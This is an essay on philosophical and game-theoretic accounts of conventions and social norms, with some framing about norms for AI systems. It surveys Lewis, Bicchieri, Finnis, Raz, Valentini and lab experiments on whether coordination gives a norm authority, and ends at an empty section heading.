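# Norms as coordination conventions: can shared expectations make a norm legitimate, and should AI systems follow and enforce the norms that prevail?

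## What is a convention, and what would it mean for one to have authority?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another pattern would have worked as well or nearly as well. Driving on the left, shaking hands with strangers and using money are the usual examples. David Hume gave the first systematic analysis of conventions in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). One of Hume's examples was two men who row a boat in time with each other without having agreed to. Little work was done on the topic after Hume until the American philosopher David Lewis rebuilt his account in the book *Convention* (1969), using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Most later work starts from Lewis's book.

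Some philosophers think a rule of this kind can bind people simply because everyone relies on it, while others think reliance alone is never enough. The dispute now matters in practice because designers of AI systems have to choose some standard of behaviour for them, and one option is whatever norms the surrounding community already follows.

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each can keep left or keep right, and neither cares which, as long as they get past each other. *Convention for One* (2026), a short paper in Lewis's tradition, uses the simplest possible payoffs for such a case, giving each driver 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

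| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff. If both keep left, a driver who switches alone lowers their own payoff from 1 to 0, and the same is true if both keep right. Each of those two cells is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by switching alone. A coordination problem is a situation with several equilibria in which each person wants to act as the others do.

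Nothing in the table favours left over right, so two perfectly rational drivers who know it still don't know which way to steer. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory of how rational players should pick among equilibria, and in a symmetrical game like this one, their theory has each player choose at random. Random choice is also an equilibrium, but it leads to a collision half the time.

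### Lewis's definition

For Lewis, a convention is a regular pattern that solves a coordination problem that keeps coming up. Take keeping left as the pattern. It is a convention in a population if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone keeps left;
2. everyone expects everyone else to keep left;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone keep left, provided that at least all but one do;
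5. some incompatible pattern exists, such as keeping right, that everyone would prefer to be universal if at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", so the convention still exists even if an occasional driver uses the wrong side.

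Critics have challenged nearly every line of this definition. Clause 4 is stricter than equilibrium, which requires only that I don't want to leave the pattern myself, because it requires that I want the last holdout to join. Drivers do want that, but the economist Robert Sugden pointed out that people who respect property don't. Suppose two people want the same object, and the rule is that whoever already holds it will fight for it and the other will yield. If fighting is harmful enough, neither gains by departing from the rule alone. But each would be happier if everyone else always yielded, so the rule fails clause 4 and property isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf would in effect drop the clause. That seems right, since many of the rules people live by settle conflicts of interest.

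Clause 3 has a similar problem. Two friends want to eat together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other restaurant and 0 for missing the friend. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but a habit of always meeting at one favours the friend who prefers it. If they try to be fair by randomising separately, they miss each other so often that each averages only 2/3, less than the 1 that the less favoured friend gets under either habit. If they both follow a single coin toss, each averages 3/2. Traffic lights work on the same principle. A convention can therefore benefit everyone but benefit some people more, at least if unequal arrangements such as always meeting at Luigi's count as conventions. They do for Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, and under the looser definition at the head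 of this section.

The common-knowledge condition raises a different problem, because people can depend on a convention while being certain that it is the one correct way to do things. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still a convention, even though they don't know that an alternative exists.

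None of this explains how the drivers came to keep left in the first place. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most picked noon at Grand Central Station. There is no logical reason to pick that answer over others, but it stands out, and each person can guess that it stands out to the other. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and Lewis called it salient. On Lewis's account, a group may first settle on a pattern by luck, by agreement or because one option is salient. Precedent then sustains the pattern, since keeping left is the obvious choice today if people kept left yesterday.

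The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that the fact that an option stands out is no reason to choose it unless one already expects others to choose it. Brian Skyrms built evolutionary models in which populations settle on signalling conventions even though no option stands out, and the starting point alone determines which convention they reach. Sugden has a strong reply, which is that people can learn from precedent only if they agree on what counts as continuing in the same way. Drivers who have kept left on every road so far could extend the pattern to all new roads or only to roads like the old ones, and they will crash unless they extend it in the same way.

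### Conventions, social norms and laws

A driver keeps left to avoid a crash and needs no threat of disapproval, but many other rules would collapse without that threat. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes these two kinds of rule by what their followers believe about other people. An *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. A *normative expectation* is the belief that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may penalise those who don't. Someone who follows a convention needs only the empirical expectation and a preference for conforming if it holds, whereas someone who follows a social norm prefers to conform only if both expectations hold.

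If everyone in a town greets by bowing and a visitor holds out a hand, the visitor looks foolish but nobody else loses much. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each of two players does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, though both would rather cooperate than cheat each other. An empirical expectation makes things worse here, because if I learn that you will certainly cooperate, I am more tempted to cheat. Once a norm of cooperation exists, backed by penalties, cheating a cooperator ranks third out of four outcomes in Bicchieri's account, instead of first. Mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are then both equilibria. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, but the players still have to believe that enough others will follow it.

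A law differs from both because a state enacts it and specifies whom it covers and what happens when someone breaks it. With a social norm, nobody can usually say when it began or exactly what it requires. People's allegiance to moral norms, at least as Bicchieri uses the term, doesn't depend on what others do. The fact that others do the same is a tolerable excuse for skipping one's dues, but no excuse for killing prisoners.

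A rule can have several of these kinds of support at once. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) follows one habit through the stages. People in a busy street drift to the right because they are used to it. Once most of them do, keeping right becomes a convention, because it is the easiest way to avoid bumping into anyone. Later they may come to feel that keeping right is proper, and then they do it even on an empty street at midnight. Driving on the left in Australia has all three supports: drivers would do it with no police on the roads, they are furious with anyone who doesn't, and the law requires it.

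### Four questions about a norm

Southwood and Eriksson separate three uses of the word "norm": what is common in a group, what the group accepts as a rule, and what is a valid rule whether or not anyone accepts it. Because these uses are easily confused, it helps to ask separately whether a given norm exists in the group, whether people accept it, whether it gives them a reason to act, and whether what it requires is correct.

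Existence and acceptance come apart more often than one might expect. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a norm and nearly all obey it. Each sees the others comply, is afraid to speak openly, and takes the others' compliance as sincere while putting their own down to social pressure. Everyone concludes that they are the lone dissenter. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Southwood and Eriksson would have to say that a rule hardly anyone privately accepts isn't a norm at all, because they define norms by acceptance. Bicchieri's usage is the more helpful one here, since people who break such a rule get punished whatever their neighbours secretly think. A *prevailing norm*, accordingly, is one that a group in fact follows and enforces, whatever its merits. (How a group settles which acts count as breaches is a large subject of its own.)

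People can also accept a norm without following it. In one of Southwood and Eriksson's examples, Moldovans all agree that one mustn't urinate in public swimming pools, all know that they agree, and do it constantly. And a convention can exist with no accepted rule behind it. Some friends meet for lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn, and each goes because the others will be there. But they dislike obligations so much that they would stop coming if anyone felt required to turn up. This looks like a clean counterexample to Lewis's view that a convention is always a socially enforced norm as well.

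Whether an accepted norm gives anyone a reason to follow it is a further question. In some communities, a family that refuses to kill a "dishonoured" daughter faces ridicule and ostracism. The norm exists there, and the threat of ostracism gives the father a motive to obey, but it hardly follows that he ought to. Bicchieri holds that people move from believing that something is done to believing that it ought to be done, and that the obligations they feel have "no deeper foundation" than habit and expectation. Anyone who thinks that conventions have authority has to show that this conclusion is too hasty.

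A rule can give people reasons to act without being correct in any interesting sense. Australian drivers have an excellent reason to keep left, although nothing makes the left side of the road inherently correct. Conversely, even if philosophers proved that people must sacrifice their lives whenever doing so would bring about more good, the proof would not make that a norm of any actual society.

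### Authority and legitimacy

A norm has authority if it can give people a reason to do something because the norm requires it. Ordinary reasons depend on the action itself. The reason to exercise, for example, is that exercise is good for you. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, contrasts this with a parent who sends a child to bed and, when the child asks why, replies "Because I told you to." The child would have just as strong a reason to obey if the parent had said "Eat your peas" instead, but would not have that reason if a stranger had given the order.

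Philosophers call such a reason *content-independent*. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define it as a reason to comply with a rule regardless of any positive assessment of what the rule requires. Their example is a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules, and so has a reason to follow even the ones that seem pointless. On Adams's more exact version, the rule's content determines which action the reason favours, but not whether the reason exists or how strong it is. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a stronger claim about authority, that a legitimate order replaces at least some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

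A convention has no parent behind it, but we can try the same two changes on the road. If everyone kept right instead of left, the driver's reason would be just as strong but would favour the right. If the rule still read "keep left" but nobody observed it, the reason would be gone. General reliance seems to do for the convention what the parent's standing does for the bedtime order. But if the rule were "keep to whichever side you like", the driver would have no reason to follow it, however popular it was. The reason therefore doesn't depend on which side the rule picks, as long as the rule coordinates drivers. Theories of law face a related difficulty, which Adams treats as one of the main puzzles about content-independence: if laws bind regardless of content, why do monstrous laws bind nobody?

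People use the word *legitimacy* mostly for institutions, and it has two senses. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has the right to make and apply rules, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that the sociologist Max Weber worked with the first sense and traced the belief to tradition, to the charisma of rulers or to trust in legality. A survey could measure sociological legitimacy, but it couldn't settle whether an institution has normative legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are rarely arguing about public opinion.

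For Buchanan and Keohane, normative legitimacy has two parts. The institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing breaches, and the people subject to the rules must have moral, content-independent reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Legitimacy requires less than justice. If only fully just institutions had the right to rule, people who disagree about justice could never agree to support one. Buchanan and Keohane say the rule of the road raises no question of legitimacy, because nobody is likely to care which side of the road is chosen. The question arises when people want a common rule but disagree about which one it should be.

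### The coordination view and its rival

The *coordination view* is that a norm can have authority over the members of a group because they rely on it to coordinate their behaviour, even if what it requires is not correct on independent grounds. The rival view is that a norm has authority only if what it requires is correct on such grounds. Sceptics about authority have long argued for something close to the rival view. Adams reports that they cannot see how a morally autonomous person could be justified in ignoring the character of an action and following the fallible will of other people.

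Defenders of the coordination view claim that shared expectations can give a norm authority, not that they always do. They may well accept that some norms are too cruel to bind anyone. Supporters of the rival view can also take conventions into account. They can say that once everyone keeps left, keeping left is the right thing to do, because anything else gets people killed. Both views imply that drivers should keep left, so this literature's favourite example can't decide between them. They differ over rules that people rely on although a better one was available, or that put the burden on a few. Honour killing is the extreme case. Bicchieri models it as an equilibrium that the whole community would gain by leaving, but that no family can safely leave on its own.

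## How can coordination give people a reason to follow a rule they did not choose?

Most drivers had no say in which side of the road their country uses, yet they clearly have a reason to keep to it. The argument for that reason goes like this:

1. People need to coordinate, because each does better if their own action fits what the others do.
2. More than one pattern of behaviour would let them do so.
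3. Most people already follow one of these patterns and expect others to follow it.
4. So each person has a reason to follow that pattern.

The argument doesn't rely on consent. Step 3 is a fact about other people. It is already true when a new driver starts driving, and the driver can't change it alone. Step 2 makes the reason for following the rule independent of the rule's merits. If only one pattern would work, people would follow it because of what it requires, just as they boil unsafe water because boiling makes it safe. But the argument gives a reason only to someone who shares the need in step 1, and other reasons may outweigh that one.

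### Following the rule you like less

The argument also covers people who would have preferred a different rule. Suppose the dealers in a market can quote weights in system A or system B. You deal with one person at a time and can't tell beforehand which system they use. Matching on A is worth 2 to you, because your own scales use it. Matching on B is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If a share *p* of the others use B, then using B is worth *p* on average and using A is worth 2(1 − *p*). B is the better choice when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, when more than two thirds of the others use B.

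| Share of the others using B | Your average from using A | Your average from using B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 67% (two thirds) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

So you should use B once more than two thirds of the others do, even though you like A twice as much. If matching others on A is worth *a* to you and matching them on B is worth *b*, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who likes A nine times as much should use B only once more than 90% of the others do. A stronger preference for A raises the threshold, but as long as matching on B is worth something to you, you should use B if enough others do.

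The same is true even if every dealer shares your preference for A. They would each get 2 if they all used A, and they each get 1 when they all use B, but no dealer can move the whole market alone. With 80% on B, more than one in six of its users would have to switch together before A became the better choice. So a dealer's reason to use B today is not a reason for the market to keep it. People's reliance on an inferior rule gives each person a reason to comply for now, but it is no reason to stop campaigning for a better one.

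### From conventions to officials

Now suppose the dealers are evenly split. Using A brings you 1 and using B brings you 0.5, so you stay with A. Then the market inspector announces that everyone should use B. If you think 90% of the dealers will go along, you can expect 0.9 from B and only 0.2 from A. The inspector hasn't changed any payoff or threatened anyone, but you now have a reason to use B. If the inspector had named A, the dealers who prefer B would have had the same kind of reason to use A. This looks like authority over the dealers, and it comes from their need for someone to pick one of the two options.

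The legal philosopher Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, built a general case for political authority on needs like this one. He argued that a group can coordinate only through unanimity or authority. Even an exchange of promises requires everyone to agree when they promise, and afterwards either everyone must keep agreeing or someone must hold them to the deal.

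The main example is a polluted river. People of good will might want to keep the water pure, or to let everyone use it as a free sewer. They might also want to sell the right to discharge waste and spend the money on other drinking water and extra health services, or to allow limited discharge under supervision. Each plan has benefits, so discussion may never produce agreement. But if a quarter of the population favours each plan and acts on it, none will do much good. (The free sewer is a doubtful example, because people who fail to agree on anything will get something very like it.) The group needs nearly everyone to follow the same plan, even though they disagree about which is best. Finnis thinks this is possible only if nearly everyone accepts that the procedure which picked a plan has settled the matter. Legal systems are suited to this because they can produce clear, public solutions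 quickly and can impose them on free-riders without much arbitrariness. Everyone knows to look to the law, which gives it what Finnis calls general salience.

People can try to follow the reasons that already apply to them directly, or they can accept someone else's directives as binding and try to follow those instead. Under Joseph Raz's *normal justification thesis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) quotes in full, the other person normally has authority over them if they are likely to act better on their reasons the second way. The directives must be based on the subject's own reasons, and the subject must let them replace their own judgement of what to do. The thesis doesn't apply where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

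Doctors can meet this test because they know more than their patients. The inspector can meet it without knowing more about weights than you do, because you have a reason to match the other dealers, and you will match more of them by following the announcement than by guessing.

Regan (1990) recounts in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"* that Raz later added a second service governments provide, helping people recognise that they have a coordination problem. People have such a problem, in the game theorists' sense, only if their situation and their wish to coordinate are common knowledge among them. Dealers who assume that everyone else is happy with two systems won't look for a common one, so recognising the problem itself takes some coordination.

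Raz denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law, even in a good society with a just legal system. He considered a river that people cooperate to keep clean, and held that it makes no difference to one's moral reasoning whether a statute, a campaign or a spontaneous habit keeps it that way, because the moral reason comes from the fact that people are cooperating. If that is right, a custom can bind people as well as a statute can. Finnis rejects the claim, for reasons that concern people who don't benefit from the clean river.

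### Information or commands

The inspector's announcement worked by changing what you expected. A newspaper that every dealer reads could have done the same by reporting that the market was moving to B. In *Authority and Convention*, the legal philosopher Leslie Green (1985) raised this objection to accounts that derive authority from coordination. People in a true coordination problem already want to do what the others do, so they need information about the others, not commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Raz's thesis, on the grounds that law can solve some problems of cooperation merely by informing people or changing their incentives.

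Finnis concedes the point for coordination problems as game theorists define them. Once the players have identified a solution, abandoning it would be so irrational that nobody has to be told to keep to it. But Finnis uses "coordination problem" in a wider sense, for any situation in which many people could gain a lot from acting together and share enough interests to find that attractive, but must somehow choose a pattern of joint action and keep to it. Finnis therefore dismissed an earlier article by Green as aimed at the wrong target.

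Regan's view is closer to Green's. An official's directive can do more than inform people of existing facts, because it can make one option stand out and so lead people to expect that others will choose it. But the directive matters only because of that effect. Regan points out that Raz nearly concedes this when he allows people to ignore a practice that the government tries to start but that doesn't catch on.

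Green seems right about the pure cases. But if two newspapers named different systems, the dealers would be no closer to coordinating, so a group gains a good deal from having one source of signals that everyone recognises. Officials can fill that role, and the coordination argument explains why people then have a reason to heed them, but not why an official may demand obedience. Owens objects in *What is the problem with authority* that Raz's account misses the fact that a command demands compliance, and that complying with it involves obeying. Other critics of Raz observe that a patient who ignores sound medical advice is foolish, but that this doesn't give the doctor standing to impose a penalty.

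### When some people would rather have no rule

Commands look more useful in mixed-motive cases, in which people share a need but have conflicting preferences. Some of these cases are still fairly easy to resolve without a command. If the two friends prefer different restaurants but usually meet at Luigi's, knowing about that habit is enough to bring them both there.

The weights market becomes a harder case when the dealers' preferences differ. Suppose half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and each gets 3 for matching on their favourite, 1 for matching on the other, and nothing for failing to match. If they all use their favourites, each finds a match half the time and averages 1.5. If the whole market settles on B, the dealers who prefer B get 3 and the rest get 1. The dealers who prefer A are now worse off than when everyone used their favourite, but each still has a reason to use B,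 because using A would get them nothing. The four-step argument applies to them in full, but it would be false to tell them that the rule serves their interests.

Finnis discusses a farmer in an even worse position, who lives on the riverbank, thinks the policy against pollution is misguided, will lose money by complying and could profit by dumping waste in secret. Finnis says this farmer has no sufficient reason to heed a campaign for clean water or join a growing custom of not polluting. A statute changes this because the farmer benefits from the same legal system in many other ways. The law protects the farm from damage, makes buyers pay for the produce and supports its price. The farmer also regards voting as a fair way to settle national questions, and expects the losers to obey when their own side wins. Fairness therefore requires the farmer to accept the system's burdens along with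 its benefits.

This is a respectable argument for obeying a law one thinks unwise, but it rests mainly on fairness. The farmer is bound by fairness to fellow citizens, and the need to coordinate explains only why there is a scheme to be fair about. The argument also lets the farmer ignore the informal custom that, on Raz's view, would have given the farmer a reason to act. That probably gives custom too little weight. In a close village, the people who expect each other to keep the stream clean may also mend the paths together and look after one another's animals, and a villager who takes the help and fouls the stream is surely treating them unfairly. But custom usually lacks a fair procedure, like the vote, by which those who dislike a rule can try to change it.

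Fairness also has limits as a source of duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the duty to do one's share is uncontroversial only for people who have accepted the benefits of a scheme, and nobody can easily decline security and public order. Even if you are foolish to refuse life insurance, a company has no right to insure you anyway and send you the bill. Some philosophers answer that we can presume everyone wants goods as basic as security. But many states discriminate against minorities, and the appeal to fairness is much weaker for people who don't receive a fair share themselves. It applies more easily to Finnis's farmer, who benefits from enforceable contracts and supported prices.

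### From "it pays me" to "I ought"

Lewis thought that even an ordinary convention comes with an "ought", for reasons Guala sets out in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*. When I conform to a convention, I do what suits my own preferences and those of most other people, who have reason to expect it of me. Other things being equal, one ought to do what suits other people's preferences, especially if they can reasonably expect it, so I presumably ought to conform. Guala replies that this "ought" comes from ordinary prudence and a general norm against harming people without good reason, neither of which is specific to conventions.

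We can test whether a duty to follow a rule remains without its supports, starting with shared expectations. If everyone else stops keeping left, a driver no longer has a reason to do so. This is consistent with the coordination argument, which bases that reason on what others do, but it means that nobody owes anything to the rule itself.

A driver who can see for miles along an empty road has no crash to avoid, and nobody is relying on the driver to keep left. Prudence and the norm against harm therefore give the driver no reason to do so. If the driver still ought to keep left, there must be some other reason, such as the value of a safe habit or respect for people who care about the rule.

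The remaining test is a breach that benefits the person who commits it and harms no one. This hardly arises in the pure driving case, because a driver who breaks the pattern in traffic is the first to suffer, but it arises constantly in large cooperative schemes. Raz pointed out that keeping waste out of rivers is useful only if enough people do it. When enough people do, one farm's waste may make no detectable difference, and the farmer saves money by dumping it. The neighbours would rather the farmer didn't, but they lose nothing. If the farmer does wrong here, fairness again explains why better than harm does.

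In each case the duty seems to last exactly as long as some independent principle supports it. This fits the rival view, whose supporters can say of driving that a convention only changes the facts to which independent moral principles apply. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, calls this the deflationary view of social norms.

### Do people come to feel bound?

People may treat a convention as binding in itself even if philosophers can't find a duty to follow it. Hume thought that conventions naturally tend to turn into norms, and Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Students at the universities of Exeter and Trento sat at separate computers in anonymous groups of three and could not communicate. Each chose between a red button and a blue one, and if all three chose the same colour, each earned 10 tokens, worth about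 30 euro cents. They played ten rounds with the same partners and saw the results after each round. Most groups soon settled on a colour and stuck to it.

Before the tenth and last round, one member of each group learned privately that the payoffs had changed. Keeping to the group's colour would earn everyone 200 tokens (about €6), while switching would earn the player 300 tokens (about €9) and leave the other two with nothing. The others did not know about the change, so the player could expect them to choose the usual colour, but they would find out afterwards what the player had done. Switching was now in the player's financial interest, and nobody could retaliate because the group would never meet again, but only 29% switched.

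Many people dislike taking money from strangers even when there is no convention against it. To measure that effect separately, the experimenters had other participants face the same choice in a single-round game. Two players had chosen Red, and the third saw this and decided whether to match them, with the same 200 or 300 tokens at stake. Without a shared history, 32% of people kept to the pattern, compared with 71% after nine rounds together. Guala attributes the difference to a pressure to conform that comes from the convention itself. The 2008 working paper on these experiments, *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms*, similarly attributes part of the conformity to outside norms of fairness and the rest to repetition.

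Guala considers two rival explanations, that players were repaying their partners' cooperation and that they pressed the usual button out of habit. To test the first, another version had a computer make the partners' moves, so that the partners had done nothing deliberate to repay, and the results were no different. If habit were the explanation, people should have learned to take the money when tempted repeatedly. A 2012 follow-up by Hodgson, Guala and two colleagues gave players four tempting rounds instead of one, and conformity in the fourth did not differ significantly from the first. Other experiments have also found that coordination breaks down after quite small changes in payoffs, which suggests that people don't follow these patterns mindlessly.

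There is good evidence that people conform even when it costs them money, but weaker evidence that they do so out of loyalty to the convention, because the single-round game removed the players' whole shared history, not just the convention. Nine rounds of earning money with the same two people might create goodwill towards them whatever the task. A better comparison would have groups spend nine rounds on a task that produces no convention, then offer them the same temptation. An experiment by Charness and Rabin, which Guala cites, gives some reason to expect goodwill to have an effect. People chose between splitting 800 tokens equally with a partner and keeping them all. When the partner had no part in the game, 78% kept everything, compared with 44% when the partner had first made a single move that gave them the choice. That 34-point shift involved no convention, yet it is nearly as large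 as the 39-point shift in Guala's comparison. The computer-controlled version is evidence against deliberate repayment in the last round, but it doesn't rule out goodwill built up earlier. Because a breach always cost the partners their money, this design also can't show whether people would feel bound to keep to a colour when leaving it hurt nobody.

If the pressure is real, it seems to apply to whatever pattern happens to be in place. In a sample of 141 participants, 93 chose Red in the first round, and Red became the convention about twice as often as Blue. Guala attributes this to Red's position on the left of the screen, where people tend to look first.

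## Is coordination enough for a moral duty, or does the duty come from somewhere else?

Suppose you have travelled to a small town for a colleague's funeral. Everyone there wears black to funerals, and you have packed a black suit and a blue one. Most people would feel that they ought to wear the black suit. The coordination argument can't explain why, because it starts from a need to match what others do, and there is no such need here. Wearing blue won't cause an accident, as driving on the wrong side of the road might, and in a town this size nobody needs black clothes to tell who the mourners are. Either the feeling is a mistake or norms can oblige people in some other way.

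The town has a second funeral custom. After the service, the mourners walk to the cemetery along an unlit road, and each wears a white sash because local drivers know to slow down when they see one. Yellow would have worked just as well if drivers had learned to look for it. The sashes prevent accidents, but the mourners think they look ridiculous and resent having to wear them. They cherish their black clothes, even though the clothes have no practical use.

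### Duties that a norm only triggers

The *deflationary view* is that a norm never creates a duty by itself. Monti (2023) rejects this view in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* but sets out the reasoning behind it. On this view, conforming to a convention has no value in itself, so a convention can give me a duty only by making the required action a way to fulfil another duty I already had. The rule of the road, for example, only triggers drivers' existing duty not to put lives at risk.

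A convention can even trigger a duty to work against it. In another of Monti's examples, a convention requires people to return escaped slaves to their owners, so anyone who knows where an escaped friend is hiding has a duty to tell nobody.

The deflationary view easily explains the duty to wear the sashes. A mourner without one may cause an accident, so mourners ought to wear them even if they dislike them. If the council closed the road during funerals, the duty would disappear.

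The duty to wear a black suit to a funeral is harder to explain. *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (Valentini, 2024) lists three independent principles that might explain why people should follow norms: don't expose others to the risk of harm, honour their legitimate expectations, and don't free-ride on their cooperation. Wearing a blue suit endangers nobody and doesn't free-ride on anyone. It may disappoint the family's expectations, but a norm can apply even when nobody expects you to follow it. If a waiter knows that a certain customer never tips, the customer disappoints no expectation by leaving nothing, yet the norm still requires a tip. Similarly, the family may know that you wear blue to every funeral and have stopped expecting anything else.

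A deflationist has a better answer. Monti notes that following a convention can be part of what it is to do something we already have reason to do, as when a country has a set form for honouring its president. Wearing black may be how people in this town honour the dead. If you ought to honour the dead anyway, you ought to wear black. On this version, people can have a duty to follow a custom with no practical use, but only if it gives them a way of doing something else they should do, and their attachment to the custom is not enough, however strong it is.

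Monti proposes that people can become accountable for following a convention because they hold each other accountable for following it. The townspeople demand black of one another, and under certain conditions this makes the demand appropriate. The proposal depends heavily on those conditions, since people make many demands of each other that they have no right to make.

### Wrongs that harm nobody

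In an earlier paper, *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini argues that the deflationary view leaves some wrongs unexplained. One of her cases resembles the driver on the empty road, but with a red light late at night. She admits that the case is weak, because many Germans would say the driver must stop, while most Southern Italians would laugh at the idea.

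In another case, you are staying at a campsite and go out for the day, leaving your grill and pans outside your tent. The Rossi family, camping next door, use them for a barbecue, clean everything and put it all back, and you never find out. The Rossis seem to have done something wrong, though not seriously wrong. But the campsite could just as acceptably have had a norm that let people borrow things whenever the owner wasn't using them, and then the Rossis would have done nothing wrong.

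Valentini gives most weight to a third case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised surveillance of international communications without warrants, and critics said this broke a 1978 law. Suppose they were right, but the surveillance was necessary to prevent serious attacks and happened only once. Bush would still seem to have owed the public an explanation, even though a law that gave the president more discretion would also have been morally acceptable.

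A deflationist can reply that officials have an independent duty to stay within whatever powers the public has given them. The campsite case is harder to explain this way, because the deflationist would need an independent duty to respect whatever property rules a group happens to have, and accepting that duty comes close to admitting that the rules have moral force.

Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, adds that it is wrong not to tip at an expensive New York restaurant even if the waiters earn much more than the diner. He also argues that the deflationary view can't explain why duties vary so much between places, such as why Londoners ought to queue for buses but Romans don't have to. This second argument is weak, because duties to keep left or right also vary between countries, and the deflationary view explains that variation.

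### Respect for people's commitments

Valentini's own explanation, the *agency-respect view*, rests on the principle that we have an obligation to respect people's commitments if they are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them isn't too great a burden on us. The obligation is *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier considerations can override it.

Valentini defines a commitment as a robust intention, one that persists even when it becomes inconvenient. A norm exists when enough people in a group publicly believe in a rule and are committed to having it serve as a general standard of behaviour. Breaking the norm disregards their commitments, so we have a duty to follow it if the commitments meet the three conditions.

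A commitment is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on reflection. Coercion, abuse of power and brainwashing all produce commitments that fail this test. Penalties alone don't make a commitment inauthentic. Valentini points out that the law punishes murder severely, but most people are genuinely committed to not murdering anyone. The second condition rules out morally impermissible commitments, such as a caste society's commitment to keeping the castes apart, though readers may supply their own theory of what morality permits. The third condition protects our own agency by limiting how much we must give up for other people's commitments. You needn't spend half your time helping a friend build a house, even if the friend is deeply committed to building it. The earlier paper stated the principle without this condition.

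A duty that passes all three tests may still be slight. The duty is stronger when the commitment is more central to people's lives and identities, so the duty not to swear in a sacred place is stronger than the duty to queue for a bus. People who follow a norm purely out of habit, or only out of respect for others who care about it, don't count as its supporters. If every mourner wore black just to please the others, there would be no commitment to respect.

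The black suit is close to an ideal case for this view. The townspeople care about the custom, it wrongs nobody, and wearing black is no burden to you. You ought to wear one even if you think the custom is pointless, and even if the family no longer expects it.

On this view, the reasons to wear the sashes depend on the kind of resentment the mourners feel. Valentini allows that people can accept a norm without liking it. If the mourners find the sashes embarrassing but on reflection support them because they prevent accidents, their commitment is authentic and calls for respect. If they wear them only because the neighbours would complain, their commitment is not authentic and does not call for respect, so the only remaining reason to wear a sash is the danger on the road.

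### Is there a duty to honour other people's convictions?

Valentini expanded the theory into a book, *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), and the journal *Analyse & Kritik* published a symposium on it the following year. In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024), Nieswandt doubts that the basic duty exists. Suppose a neighbour parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag, and has put leaflets in every mailbox saying it would be nice if passers-by stood briefly to attention. The neighbour is sincere, the cause is permissible and standing still takes little effort. Nieswandt thinks passers-by have no duty to comply, and that if they have any reason to, it is more likely to be the neighbour's happiness than their convictions.

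The neighbour example also raises a problem about norms. If authentic commitments call for respect, it shouldn't matter whether one person or a whole community holds them. But it does seem to matter, since standing for the anthem at a public ceremony is at least plausibly a duty. Nieswandt concludes that social agreement can create duties that an individual's state of mind cannot create.

Valentini's paper offers material for a partial answer. Respect for other people's religion requires us to make room for it, for instance by moving a meeting so a colleague can go to church. It doesn't require us to convert, because a norm requiring everyone to convert would violate freedom of conscience and so be impermissible. One could try a similar argument about the neighbour, that nobody may make such demands on strangers.

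Lovett has counterexamples that are harder to exclude in this way. If all of France became committed to Londoners' playing rock-paper-scissors for places on the bus, Londoners would have no duty at all to play, even though allocating places by chance isn't immoral and some of them wouldn't mind. Similarly, if I intend you to wear red when we meet, simply because I think it suits you, you don't acquire even a slight duty to do so. Lovett argues that norms themselves determine which commitments count. By our norms, what you wear is usually your own business, but I may ask for formal clothes at my wedding. This is a serious problem for Valentini, because if norms determine whose commitments we must respect, respect for commitments can't be what gives all norms their force.

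Nieswandt also objects that the three conditions are too vague to guide anyone. Standing for the national anthem takes little effort, but a pacifist may regard it as a betrayal, so it is unclear whether the cost of standing is high or low. Valentini answers the charge of emptiness by calling it "a feature, not a bug" that people with different moral theories can all use the principle. That is a fair answer about permissibility, since any theory on which norms bind within moral limits must get those limits from somewhere. It is less convincing about cost, because the principle itself introduces that condition.

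### How strong is the duty?

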